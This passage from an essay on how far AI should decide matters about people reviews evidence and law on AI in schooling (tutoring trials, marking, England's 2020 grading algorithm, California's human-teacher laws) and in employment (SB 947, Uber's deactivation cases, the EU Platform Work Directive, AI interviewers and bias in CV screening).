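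The court cannot take as long as it likes, even to keep the decision human. Delay harms children too, so English law sets a 26-week limit for care cases, which courts often exceed. If machines handled most claims over unpaid invoices, judges would have more days for cases like hers, provided the ministry let the courts keep those judges.

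## Which decisions about learners need a teacher?

On Monday a chemistry teacher in England explains why ice floats and gives her class problems to practise. On Tuesday she marks their tests. On Wednesday she decides whether Amira, one of her pupils, should take the foundation or the higher version of the GCSE, the exam English pupils sit at sixteen. The foundation version is easier, but it caps her grade at 5 out of 9, and many schools don't admit pupils with a 5 to the advanced course that medical schools require. Long before any of this, somebody decided that children should learn chemistry, and why.

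The same rule about AI is unlikely to suit both classroom explanations and exam decisions. A teacher who explains something poorly on Monday can try again on Tuesday, but if she is wrong about an exam, a student may never become a doctor.

### Explaining and practising

AI systems explain school subjects well and at any hour, but they will also do the pupil's work. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey practised maths with only their textbooks and notes, with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a version that used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised marks during practice by 48%, and the hint-giving version by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had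 one. Those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as the textbook group, despite their much higher marks in practice.

Pupils who choose their own tools may lose more. Strömberg, Lei and Wu studied 26,811 pupils in a Chinese county for *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026). After pupils took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45, but within six months their scores in closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. About four-fifths of the users finished so quickly, and with such good marks, that AI was probably doing their homework. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. Because pupils decided for themselves whether to use AI, these results may overstate its harm. A pupil who has stopped caring about school may start copying from a chatbot, but might have done worse in exams anyway.

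A randomised experiment with American undergraduates had a better result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let some of them use AI. Those allowed to use it scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile. A week later they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, though that difference could be due to chance. Most AI users had asked for explanations, but the 9% who only had AI do the work for them had lost their advantage by the second week.

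So the effect depends largely on whether the pupil still does the thinking. Software can encourage that by giving hints instead of answers, which makes this mostly an objection about how well the software works. But a pupil who finds the hints annoying can open an ordinary chatbot in another window, and a teacher in the room can notice.

### With a teacher, or instead of one

Many of the trials with good results kept a person involved, though in different roles. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) describes software that advises tutors during a lesson, for instance by suggesting a question that would help a pupil find her own mistake. In a trial with about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, pupils whose tutors had the software were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic. The gain was about 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. The software cost around $20 per tutor per year.

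*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the maths platform Eedi, describes a British trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil got a question wrong, Google's model LearnLM drafted each message to them, and a human tutor approved, edited or rewrote it. These pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those who got a written hint. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors alone could be due to chance.

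The tutors' edits are more informative than the scores. Tutors changed about a quarter of the 3,617 messages but found only five factual errors. The most common reason for an edit was that LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had lost patience. About a fifth of the edits concerned tone. One tutor liked to greet a pupil she had helped before ("Oh Sarah, it's you again. Hi!"), which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier sessions. Better software could learn when to stop asking questions and could remember Sarah, but it is unclear whether she would feel recognised by it.

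In the largest of these trials, teachers designed the AI themselves, building tools such as practice tutors and simulated clients. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and maths courses. The researchers randomly chose which classes got the tools immediately and which got them a term later. Scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59. Engagement and satisfaction didn't measurably change.

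Li and colleagues attribute the gain in their trial to the instructors' knowledge of their own students. They may be right, but the trial compared instructor-designed AI with no such AI, not with an off-the-shelf chatbot. Contractor and Reyes found a similar gain from access to ordinary ChatGPT.

Fewer trials have tested AI in place of a teacher. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested an AI science tutor in English schools but, as is typical, covered only revision of topics that pupils had already studied in class. One exception is a Harvard experiment by Kestin and colleagues (2025), in which physics students learned more from an AI tutor at home than from a well-taught class. But the course staff had carefully designed the tutor, and the students were exceptionally motivated. Alpha School, a private American chain, goes further by having pupils learn academic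 subjects from software for about two hours a day, while adults called "guides" motivate them. Parents pay tens of thousands of dollars a year, so high test scores there don't show how much the software contributes. There is good evidence that AI can help when a teacher is in charge, but it doesn't establish that AI fails without one.

### Marking

Marking seems easier to automate because a second marker can check the result. Human marking, the standard a machine would have to match, is also less reliable than many pupils suppose. In 2018 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, estimated that 96% of pupils in maths, but only 52% in combined English language and literature, get the grade that senior examiners would have given them.

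Tate and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT gave school essays exactly the same score as a human marker about 40% of the time, while two humans agree about half the time. Johnson and Zhang (2024) had GPT-4o score over 13,000 essays by American pupils on a six-point scale. It scored most groups about 0.9 points lower than human markers did, and Asian American pupils about 1.1 points lower. An exam board could add 0.9 to every score, but it could remove the remaining 0.2-point gap only by marking Asian American pupils by a different rule. Current models are much stronger, so agreement is probably higher now, but a board would still have to test for bias.

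Human and machine markers also face the problem that a good essay no longer shows that its author learned anything. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students who had AI do all the work submitted essays that scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but they had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. This is a reason to base grades on supervised work.

Without AI, pupils would often get no comments on their practice essays. A teacher with 150 pupils needs 25 hours to spend ten minutes on each pupil's essay. Meyer and colleagues (2024) found that German pupils revised their essays slightly better with AI feedback than with none, and felt more motivated.

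Pupils may be able to use comments on their work even if they think nobody has read it. Lipnevich and Smith (2009) gave college students detailed comments on an essay and told some that their instructor had written them and others that a computer had. Both groups revised their essays better than students who got no comments. The source has more effect on students' opinions of the feedback. Nazaretsky and colleagues (2024) found that students rated AI feedback lower once they knew where it came from. But these were brief encounters, and a pupil who writes forty essays a year knowing that nobody will read them may stop trying to say anything.

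Teachers also learn things from marking, such as that half the class has confused mass with weight. Some instructors in the trial by Li and colleagues got this kind of information from chat logs instead, which helped them "see where people are getting tripped up."

Authorities disagree about automating marks that count towards a qualification. Since December 2023, Texas has used software to score most written answers in its state tests, with people rescoring about a quarter. In 2024, Ofqual told exam boards in England that AI may not be the sole marker. Human markers agree so poorly in English that accuracy alone is a weak defence of that rule. A stronger defence is that a pupil who challenges her grade needs someone who can explain what was wrong with her answer and correct the mark, though a right to human review on request would also give her that.

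### England's grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. Pupils still needed grades, particularly for A-levels, the exams that decide university places in England. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked schools for the grade each pupil would probably have got, and for a ranking of the pupils in each subject. The teachers' grades were generous, and would have given an A or A* to about 38% of A-level entries, compared with about 25% in 2019. Ofqual used an algorithm because the education secretary had told it to keep results in line with earlier years.

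For each subject at each school, the algorithm started with the school's grades from the previous three years. It adjusted them if the current pupils had done better or worse at GCSE than their predecessors, then assigned the resulting grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them. In larger classes, it did not use the grades teachers had proposed.

Suppose twenty pupils take chemistry at a school, and their GCSE results resemble those of earlier years.

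| Grade | School's past results | Teachers' grades | Algorithm's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 2 pupils | 1 pupil |
| B | 20% | 5 | 4 |
| C | 40% | 9 | 8 |
| D or E | 30% | 4 | 6 |
| Fail | 5% | 0 | 1 |

Seven of the twenty pupils get a lower grade than their teachers proposed. The pupil ranked second gets a B, however good she is, because the school's past results allow only one A. The pupil ranked last fails because, on average, one pupil in twenty failed in the past.

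Schools published the real results on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered about 39% of the teachers' A-level grades, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2%. Its statistics were unreliable for small groups, so classes of five or fewer kept their teachers' grades, and slightly larger classes got a mixture of the teachers' grades and the algorithm's. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensives. Pupils lost university places, and some protested outside the education ministry. Scotland had already abandoned a similar system. On 17 August the government gave way, and every pupil received the higher of the teachers' grade and the algorithm's.

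The algorithm succeeded in keeping national results close to those of 2019, while the teachers' grades did not. It was less accurate for individual pupils. When Ofqual tested it on the 2019 entries, it got the exact grade right only about 60% of the time in many subjects, even though Ofqual had ranked pupils by their real exam results.

But pupils accept exam grades in English that are hardly more reliable than the algorithm's. An exam grade depends on what the pupil wrote, so she could have earned a better one. In 2020, however, the pupil ranked second could have done nothing to get an A, because the results of pupils who had already left set the limit. Huq distinguishes betting on a laptop screen from looking at it. Similarly, the algorithm might have been a good bet about the class, but nobody had looked at the pupil's work. She could not appeal on that ground, because appeals went through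 the school and mostly concerned errors in the data.

The 2020 grading case is poor evidence that only a person may grade, because pupils would have had the same complaint if a clerk had applied Ofqual's rule by hand. A machine that marked each pupil's own script would have avoided the main objection. People had also made many of the decisions. A minister chose the aim, Ofqual chose the rule, and teachers ranked the pupils.

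### Placement and exclusion

The government's remedy was to trust the teachers, but teachers can also misjudge pupils they know. Burgess and Greaves (2013) compared teachers' assessments of eleven-year-olds in England with the pupils' results on externally marked tests, and found that teachers tended to underrate Black Caribbean pupils relative to white ones. Card and Giuliano (2016) studied a large American school district where pupils had entered programmes for the gifted mainly when a teacher or parent referred them. When the district began to screen everyone with the same test, without changing the entry standard, the share of Black pupils it placed in these programmes rose by 80% and the share of Hispanic pupils by 130%.

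Software that reads every pupil's record could do the same for exam tiers, by picking out pupils like Amira whom a teacher might overlook. But it shouldn't put her in the lower tier by itself. Her marks may have dropped in the spring because her mother was ill, and her record doesn't show how much she wants to be a doctor, but a teacher can ask her. As with *AllotNet*'s rule on refusals, it makes sense to let software offer an opportunity but require a person to decide before anyone is denied one.

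Excluding a pupil more clearly needs a person, because the school is blaming the pupil for something. The US Supreme Court held in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975) that schools must tell even a pupil facing a short suspension what the accusation is and let them give their side. An AI system could record the pupil's account, but someone at the school should have to hear it, decide whether to believe it, and answer to the parents.

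### What school is for

The philosopher Gert Biesta objects to judging education by learning outcomes alone. In *Good Education in an Age of Measurement* (2010), he distinguishes three purposes. *Qualification* gives pupils knowledge and skills. *Socialisation* introduces them to the traditions and practices of a society. *Subjectification* helps them become people who act for themselves and aren't merely the objects of other people's plans. The tutoring trials mostly measure qualification.

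In *The Rediscovery of Teaching* (2017), Biesta compares a learner who only adapts to her surroundings with a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot gets better at covering the room, but the question of whether it should do so never arises. Biesta thinks a pupil faces that sort of question only when something she wasn't looking for reaches her from outside. He calls this being taught *by* someone, as opposed to learning *from* them as one learns from a book. If a pupil says she needs chemistry only for the exam, a chatbot can help her pass it. Her teacher might tell her that an exam is a poor reason to study anything and lend her Primo Levi's *The Periodic Table*.

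An AI tutor could recommend Levi too, and designers could tell it to challenge pupils more often. Biesta's defenders would have to reply that a challenge counts only if it comes from someone who means it, which relies again on the premises about recognition. Many teachers also go a year without interrupting anyone in this sense. His argument is more convincing as a warning about aims. A school that buys a tutor designed to raise test scores has chosen qualification over the other two purposes, perhaps without discussing it. Software can't settle that choice, because it has no correct answer, and parents, teachers and voters should make it openly.

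Socialisation may depend on classmates as much as on teachers. Monash Lens' *Social de-skilling* describes the protests against Summit Learning, a computer-based teaching system that American schools tried before today's chatbots. Pupils in Brooklyn walked out because the system kept them at computers instead of with teachers and classmates. One parent said her daughter wore earmuffs to block out the sound of other pupils.

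All this assumes that there is a teacher to keep. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, notes that about 70% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a simple text. Sub-Saharan Africa also has a severe shortage of teachers. A child in a class of eighty with an unqualified teacher has more urgent problems than losing the kind of encounter Biesta describes.

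Their trial took place in nine schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Fifteen-year-olds attended up to twelve 90-minute sessions after school. They worked in pairs with a chatbot, while teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept them on task. Students randomly assigned to the programme scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English, and 0.31 higher on a test that also covered digital skills and AI. They also got up to 18 extra hours of English practice, so some of the gain might have come without a chatbot.

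A trial in Sierra Leone avoided that problem by using AI within normal lessons. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms, half of which used Google's Gemini in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Scores in the classrooms using Gemini rose by 0.26 standard deviations. The estimated gain was larger for stronger pupils, at about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for one who started equally far below. The pupils most hurt by a shortage of good teachers may therefore be the ones who still need a person's help.

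Teachers led the lessons in both trials, so the trials support giving AI to teachers who are stretched or poorly trained. The case for teaching without a teacher rests on studies like a trial in Ghana, which De Simone and colleagues also describe. Pupils studied maths independently with an AI tutor on a phone for an hour a week and improved by 0.36 standard deviations more than pupils without it. If no teacher is available, a rule that only a person may teach would deprive children of that gain and give them nothing in return.

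### California's human teachers

In the summer of 2026, California passed two laws to ensure that its teachers are human. Governor Newsom signed one of them, AB 2148, on 30 June. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026), is one short section of the Education Code. It defines a public school employee, including teachers, counsellors and principals, as "a natural person", and does the same for "a contractor performing services in a public school".

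According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill was meant to ensure that pupils' interactions with school staff are with people and not AI. Besides a definition, the April version included a ban on schools and colleges requiring educators to use educational technology, according to the Assembly Committee on Education's *AB 2148* (2026). Lawmakers narrowed the bill because of concerns about how it would work in practice, as Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026) reports.

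Governor Newsom signed SB 928, which covers California State University, on 27 August. It requires every faculty employee, and the "instructor of record" for every course, to be a person who meets the university's requirements for the post (GovBuddy, *SB 928*, 2026). The law explicitly allows staff to use AI tools. Similar laws from 2024 and 2025 already cover the state's community colleges (Office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes, *Cervantes' Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*).

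The faculty union sponsored SB 928 and argued that students need "real educators who know them". The union was also protecting jobs, though Zinshteyn (2026), in *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them*, found few examples of Cal State trying to replace faculty with AI. An argument for the bill in a California Legislature analysis also includes the complaint that the university signed a very large contract with OpenAI without the faculty's consent.

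Neither law has an exception for AI that teaches better than people, so both enforce an objection in principle. But they only require a person to hold the post, not to make the decisions. A university could name one professor as instructor of record for 2,000 students she doesn't know and have software teach them, mark their essays and propose their grades. A public school could copy Alpha School's model, since its guides are natural persons, even if the guides decided nothing.

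A law aimed at the decisions could instead let schools use whatever works for practice and routine marking, but require a teacher who has talked to Amira to decide whether she goes into the lower tier.

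## Should software hire, discipline or dismiss people?

A warehouse in California advertises one job and gets 400 applications. In the same week, its software flags Luis, who has collected goods from the shelves there for three years, as one of the slowest workers and recommends dismissing him. To fill the vacancy, the employer has to reject 399 people, and spending ten minutes on each application would take about 67 hours. The dismissal decision concerns only Luis, and his employer already knows a lot about him.

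Lawmakers tend to put more safeguards on the decision to dismiss Luis than on the choice among applicants. Luis has planned his life around his wage, while each rejected applicant loses what was on average a 1 in 400 chance of a job. Dismissing Luis for slow work also means blaming him, and he may have an explanation. Choosing among applicants is mostly prediction, and Huq argues that statistics about similar people are a more acceptable basis for prediction than for blame.

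But applicants can lose as much as Luis if software turns them down everywhere, and they are less likely to find out. Luis knows he has lost his job, and his colleagues know how fast he works, but a rejected applicant usually doesn't know who got the job or why. So Luis most needs someone to hear his side, while the applicants most need someone to check all 400 results for bias.

California's rules roughly follow this division. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes that state regulations have applied anti-discrimination duties to employers' automated tools since October 2025. But the regulations don't require a person to choose among applicants. A newer law, SB 947, requires a person to be involved in discipline and dismissal but doesn't cover hiring. EU law distinguishes less between hiring and these decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR can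 apply to both, and the AI Act classes software for either as high-risk.

### SB 947 and the slow worker

Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text applies to public and private employers (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). It covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human discretion, but not calculators, databases or spam filters.

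Under the Act, an employer may not "rely solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The Act doesn't define "primarily".

Suppose the warehouse expects 100 items an hour, and Luis averaged 82 over ten shifts of equal length. On six shifts he worked in the ordinary aisles and picked 100 an hour. On the other four his supervisor sent him to the heavy goods aisle, where he averaged 55, like everybody else. He is as fast as his colleagues in both places, but the software compares his overall average with the target.

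A reviewer who opens the scanner log, works out the average and gets 82 has corroborated the output, because the Act lets her use either the data behind it or other information, such as a manager's evaluation, the personnel file or interviews with witnesses. The statute makes this other information optional, although CDF Labor Law, an employment law firm, told employers that a manager "will need to" look at such records. If the reviewer spent five minutes with the supervisor, she would learn about the heavy goods and have to call the output misleading, but nothing obliges her to ask. The Act also doesn't specify how much time, training or authority she must have, although her involvement means little without them.

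If the warehouse dismisses Luis, it must give him a separate notice in plain language. In it, the employer has to tell him that it relied primarily on software, that a person corroborated the output, that it may not retaliate against him for using his rights, and whom he can contact. He can also request a "meaningful, objective description" of his own data. With this information, he could probably work out what went wrong. But he gets the notice with the dismissal, and the contact person only has to give him information, not reconsider the decision.

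Luis gets neither the notice nor the description if the warehouse decides that the score was just one factor among several. The Act partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used software for the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. This could help Luis a great deal, since the warehouse holds all the records. But the clause applies this shift to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and omits termination. A court may treat the omission as a drafting slip, but an employer's lawyer could argue that the shift doesn't cover termination.

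The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each unlawful dismissal counted as one violation, a warehouse with 40 in a year would owe $20,000, which is less than a reviewer's salary. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also sue for an injunction and damages, including punitive damages, so the total could be much higher. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, confirms that Luis can't sue under the Act himself.

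The Act doesn't apply to workers under a collective agreement that waives it in clear terms, sets wages and working conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". It sets no minimum for that protection, so a union could agree to a waiver in exchange for higher pay and a weak clause about software, and Luis would lose his rights under the Act even if he voted against the deal. But he might also gain stronger protection against dismissal. Most employment in California is "at will", meaning that an employer can dismiss someone without a good reason as long as the real reason isn't illegal. Union contracts commonly require just cause and let a dismissed worker take the case to an outside arbitrator, which would protect Luis far more than a notice and a phone number.

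At-will employment also limits what the Act can do for everyone else. SB 947 regulates bad reasons more strictly when they come from software than when they come from a person. If the reviewer finds the score misleading, the warehouse can't use it, but a manager can still dismiss Luis the next day out of dislike.

### Why Newsom vetoed the first version

California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025 that would have required employers to tell workers in advance about automated systems used in many kinds of employment decisions, and to tell applicants when such systems helped choose among them. Governor Newsom vetoed it that October, partly because of what he called "unfocused notification" requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*. He thought the bill would burden even businesses that used harmless tools.

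SB 947 replaces the advance notice with one that employers send after disciplining or dismissing someone, and requires it only when software was the main basis for the decision. Newsom had a point, because a list of every program the warehouse uses would tell Luis very little, and he probably wouldn't read it. But an advance notice explaining how the software measured speed would have let him raise the heavy goods problem while he still had a job.

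Successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers narrowed the new bill further during 2026. They removed workers' right to bring their own lawsuits, changed "worker" to "employee", and replaced a copy of the worker's last 12 months of data with a description of it. With a copy, Luis could match his four slow shifts to the days he spent in the heavy goods aisle, but a description might give him only the average.

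They also deleted most references to "deactivation", the term for a platform such as Uber shutting a worker out of its app. California treats most app-based drivers as independent contractors, so the Act probably does nothing for them. Employers still objected. In May, the California Farm Bureau complained of new compliance requirements and potential legal liability in *Automated Decision-Making System, Tech Displacement Notification Bills Clear Senate* (2026). Removing workers' right to sue reduced the liability, but it also left enforcement to officials who may never hear about a case like Luis's.

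### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In 2021, the Amsterdam district court had to decide whether a human check on dismissals was real. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its software signalled possible fraud, and the drivers argued that this broke Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber replied that an "Operational Risk team" made the decisions based on the software's signals (EU Law Analysis, 2021), and the court accepted that account.

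In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion for three of the four, holding that software alone had made those decisions. Uber's protocols required its staff to look beyond the software at other facts, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber claimed that its reviewers in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but it couldn't show that their work was much more than a "purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

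The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating him, which the court took as credible evidence of human intervention. An interview shows that someone had a chance to learn information the software lacked, but not that the interviewer could change the result. Still, the court was right to ask for evidence of what the reviewers had done in these cases rather than rely on Uber's written procedure, which looked quite good.

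The court also ordered Uber to explain its decisions. It rejected trade secrecy as grounds for withholding relevant information, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023 a court found that Uber still hadn't complied for two drivers. It ordered Uber to pay them €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The drivers had to litigate for years to get this order.

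In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million in a separate case, which began with complaints from 171 French drivers. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud and had deactivated others, sometimes permanently, for poor customer ratings (EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). This time the regulators found no human review. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French authority CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

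Uber has appealed. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company denied ever automating permanent deactivations and said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also pointed out that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But even a brief suspension costs a driver income, which a later review doesn't automatically restore. If the software flags a driver for possible detours to inflate fares, the company can usually wait for someone to check the route before suspending him. An accusation that he assaulted a passenger is more urgent, so the case for letting software suspend him until a person can review the accusation is much stronger.

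### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is stricter. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. It makes no exception for urgent suspensions, so a platform that wants to suspend drivers quickly at night needs staff who work at night.

| | SB 947 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Employees | People who work through platforms, whether employed or self-employed |
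| Who decides | The employer may rely mainly on software if a person corroborates the output | A person |
| What the reviewer needs | Not specified | Competence, training and authority to override the software, and protection from punishment for doing so |
| What the worker receives | Notice that software was the main basis, and a description of their data on request | Written reasons, at the latest on the day the decision takes effect |
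| What the worker can do next | Contact a person for information, or complain to the Labor Commissioner | Ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks |

The two laws protect almost opposite groups. If Luis's warehouse were in Poland, the directive wouldn't protect him because he doesn't work through a platform, though he could still use Article 22. SB 947 gives an Uber driver in Los Angeles little or no protection. The directive does much more to ensure that a person really makes the decision, because it gives reviewers authority and lets workers have the decision reviewed. But inspectors will still have to examine what reviewers do, as the Amsterdam court did.

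Most of the people the directive covers can't use it yet. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark.

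About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. In the 23 countries that are late in writing the directive into national law, a courier generally can't enforce it against a private company and has to rely on Article 22 and a lawsuit like the one the Uber drivers brought. The European Commission can take those governments to court, and the court may fine them, but the money doesn't go to the couriers.

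### AI interviewers

The best evidence on AI in employment concerns hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied about 70,000 people who applied for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned some applicants to a human interviewer and others to an AI voice agent, and let a third group choose. In every group, human recruiters assessed the interviews and decided who got an offer.

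About 9.7% of applicants interviewed by the AI received an offer, compared with 8.7% of those interviewed by a person, an increase of 12%. The number who started work rose by 18%, and the number still employed after 30 days rose by 17%. The AI interviews identified more people who met the same standard, but since the last two figures are almost the same, those workers were probably no more likely to stay. The AI covered more of the relevant topics, which gave recruiters more information.

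Applicants didn't seem to mind being interviewed by AI. Of those given a choice, 78% picked it, and reports of gender discrimination fell by almost half. About 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical problems, though better software has presumably made these less common since.

This is strong evidence for letting AI gather the facts in large-scale hiring for entry-level jobs, but not for letting it make the offers, which it never did. Applicants may like a machine that asks everybody the same questions, but the evidence doesn't show whether people would accept it at a disciplinary hearing, where Luis would need someone to ask why he was slow on Thursday.

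### Ranking CVs

Software often ranks CVs before anyone gets an interview, and the evidence on this use is more worrying. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) put names associated with different groups on more than 500 CVs and used three language models to match them to job descriptions. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%.

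Later studies of chatbots found smaller biases, and some went the other way. David Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of equally qualified CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The models chose the woman about 57% of the time and the first CV about 63% of the time. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An and colleagues (2025) had several models score about 361,000 invented CVs. The models scored women higher and Black men lower than white men with otherwise identical CVs, enough to change a candidate's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

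Human recruiters aren't free of bias either. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about 2 percentage points less likely to hear back. An and colleagues found a bias of similar size, but they simulated hiring, while Kline, Rose and Walters measured real replies.

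Bias of this kind is an objection to how well the software performs. An employer can remove the names, shuffle the order of the CVs and send the same CV through the system a thousand times with one detail changed, which it can't do with a recruiter. It has to keep testing, because a new model may have a different bias. Having a person review the software's recommendations at the end is a weaker remedy. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 528 participants saw biased AI recommendations and followed the severely biased ones up to 90% of the time.

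Even if software were no more biased than people, it could also shut the same applicants out of many firms at once. Suppose a good applicant has an odd CV that half of recruiters would overlook, and she applies to ten firms. If ten recruiters judge her independently, the chance that all of them overlook her is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If all ten firms use the same model, and it overlooks half of the applicants like her, then all ten firms overlook that same half. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but with a shared model the errors all fall on the same people. *Picking on the Same Person?* (Bommasani et al., 2022) discusses this effect.

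*Mobley v. Workday* is an American lawsuit over whether hiring software discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its software discriminates and argues that its customers make the hiring decisions.

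In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she let Mobley pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but the agency ruling matters because each employer saw only its own rejection of Mobley, so only Workday could have seen a pattern.

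### Consistency and context

Employers want software because it treats people consistently, reduces favouritism and saves money. The evidence for their view is strongest in hiring. The AI interviewer was more thorough than recruiters, and managers' instincts about applicants are often poor. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a computer-scored job test. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, and the more often managers overruled its recommendations, the worse their hires were. If those managers had known something useful that the test missed, their hires should have done better.

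Workers want reasons, attention to their circumstances and someone to appeal to, though the evidence for this is mostly about people who already have work. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the company later cleared nearly half of that group of wrongdoing. The survey relies on workers' own accounts and can't show whether a human manager would have made fewer mistakes. But it suggests that reviewing these decisions uncovers many errors, so an appeal is worth having.

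These findings conflict less than they seem to. A manager who has met an applicant for half an hour usually knows little that a good test wouldn't show, while a supervisor who has worked with Luis for three years may know a great deal that a test would miss. The time needed for human review is also less of a concern for dismissals than for hiring. If the warehouse dismisses 40 people a year and replaces all of them, spending two hours on each dismissal would take 80 hours. Reading 400 applications for each of the 40 vacancies, at ten minutes apiece, would take almost 2,700 hours.

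Favouritism is also the employers' most serious argument for using software in dismissals, because the supervisor who knows about the heavy goods may be the one who wants Luis gone. But an employer can use software to check for favouritism without letting it choose whom to dismiss. The supervisor would propose the dismissal and give her reasons, and the software would look for workers with similar records whom she had kept. If it found twelve, somebody senior could ask her why she had kept them but wanted to dismiss Luis. This would give Luis more protection than SB 947 does, because he would have some protection from his supervisor as well as from the scanner log.

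## Can democratic choices be delegated to AI?

The relief agency, the court and the warehouse all apply rules that somebody else made. In a democracy, the people who live under the rules are supposed to have a say in making them. Suppose the river that wrecked the flood victim's house will probably flood again. Her town could build a wall, which would protect 3,000 homes but close off the harbour the town grew up around, or it could pay the 400 households nearest the river to move uphill. Engineers can estimate the costs and risks of both plans, but they can't calculate how much the harbour is worth to the townspeople.

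The town could hand over very different amounts of this choice.

| Degree of delegation | What AI would do in the town | Nearest real example |
|---|---|---|
| Informing voters | Explain the two plans and how to vote | Chatbots before the 2026 US midterms |
| Helping groups agree | Draft a statement that both sides can accept | Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" |
| Standing in for voters | Vote as each resident probably would | Experiments with "digital twins" |
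| Holding office | Sit on the council or award the building contract | Albania's AI "minister", Diella |
| Holding final authority | Decide, with nobody able to overrule it | None in government, though an investment fund once tried it with ordinary software |

### Informing voters

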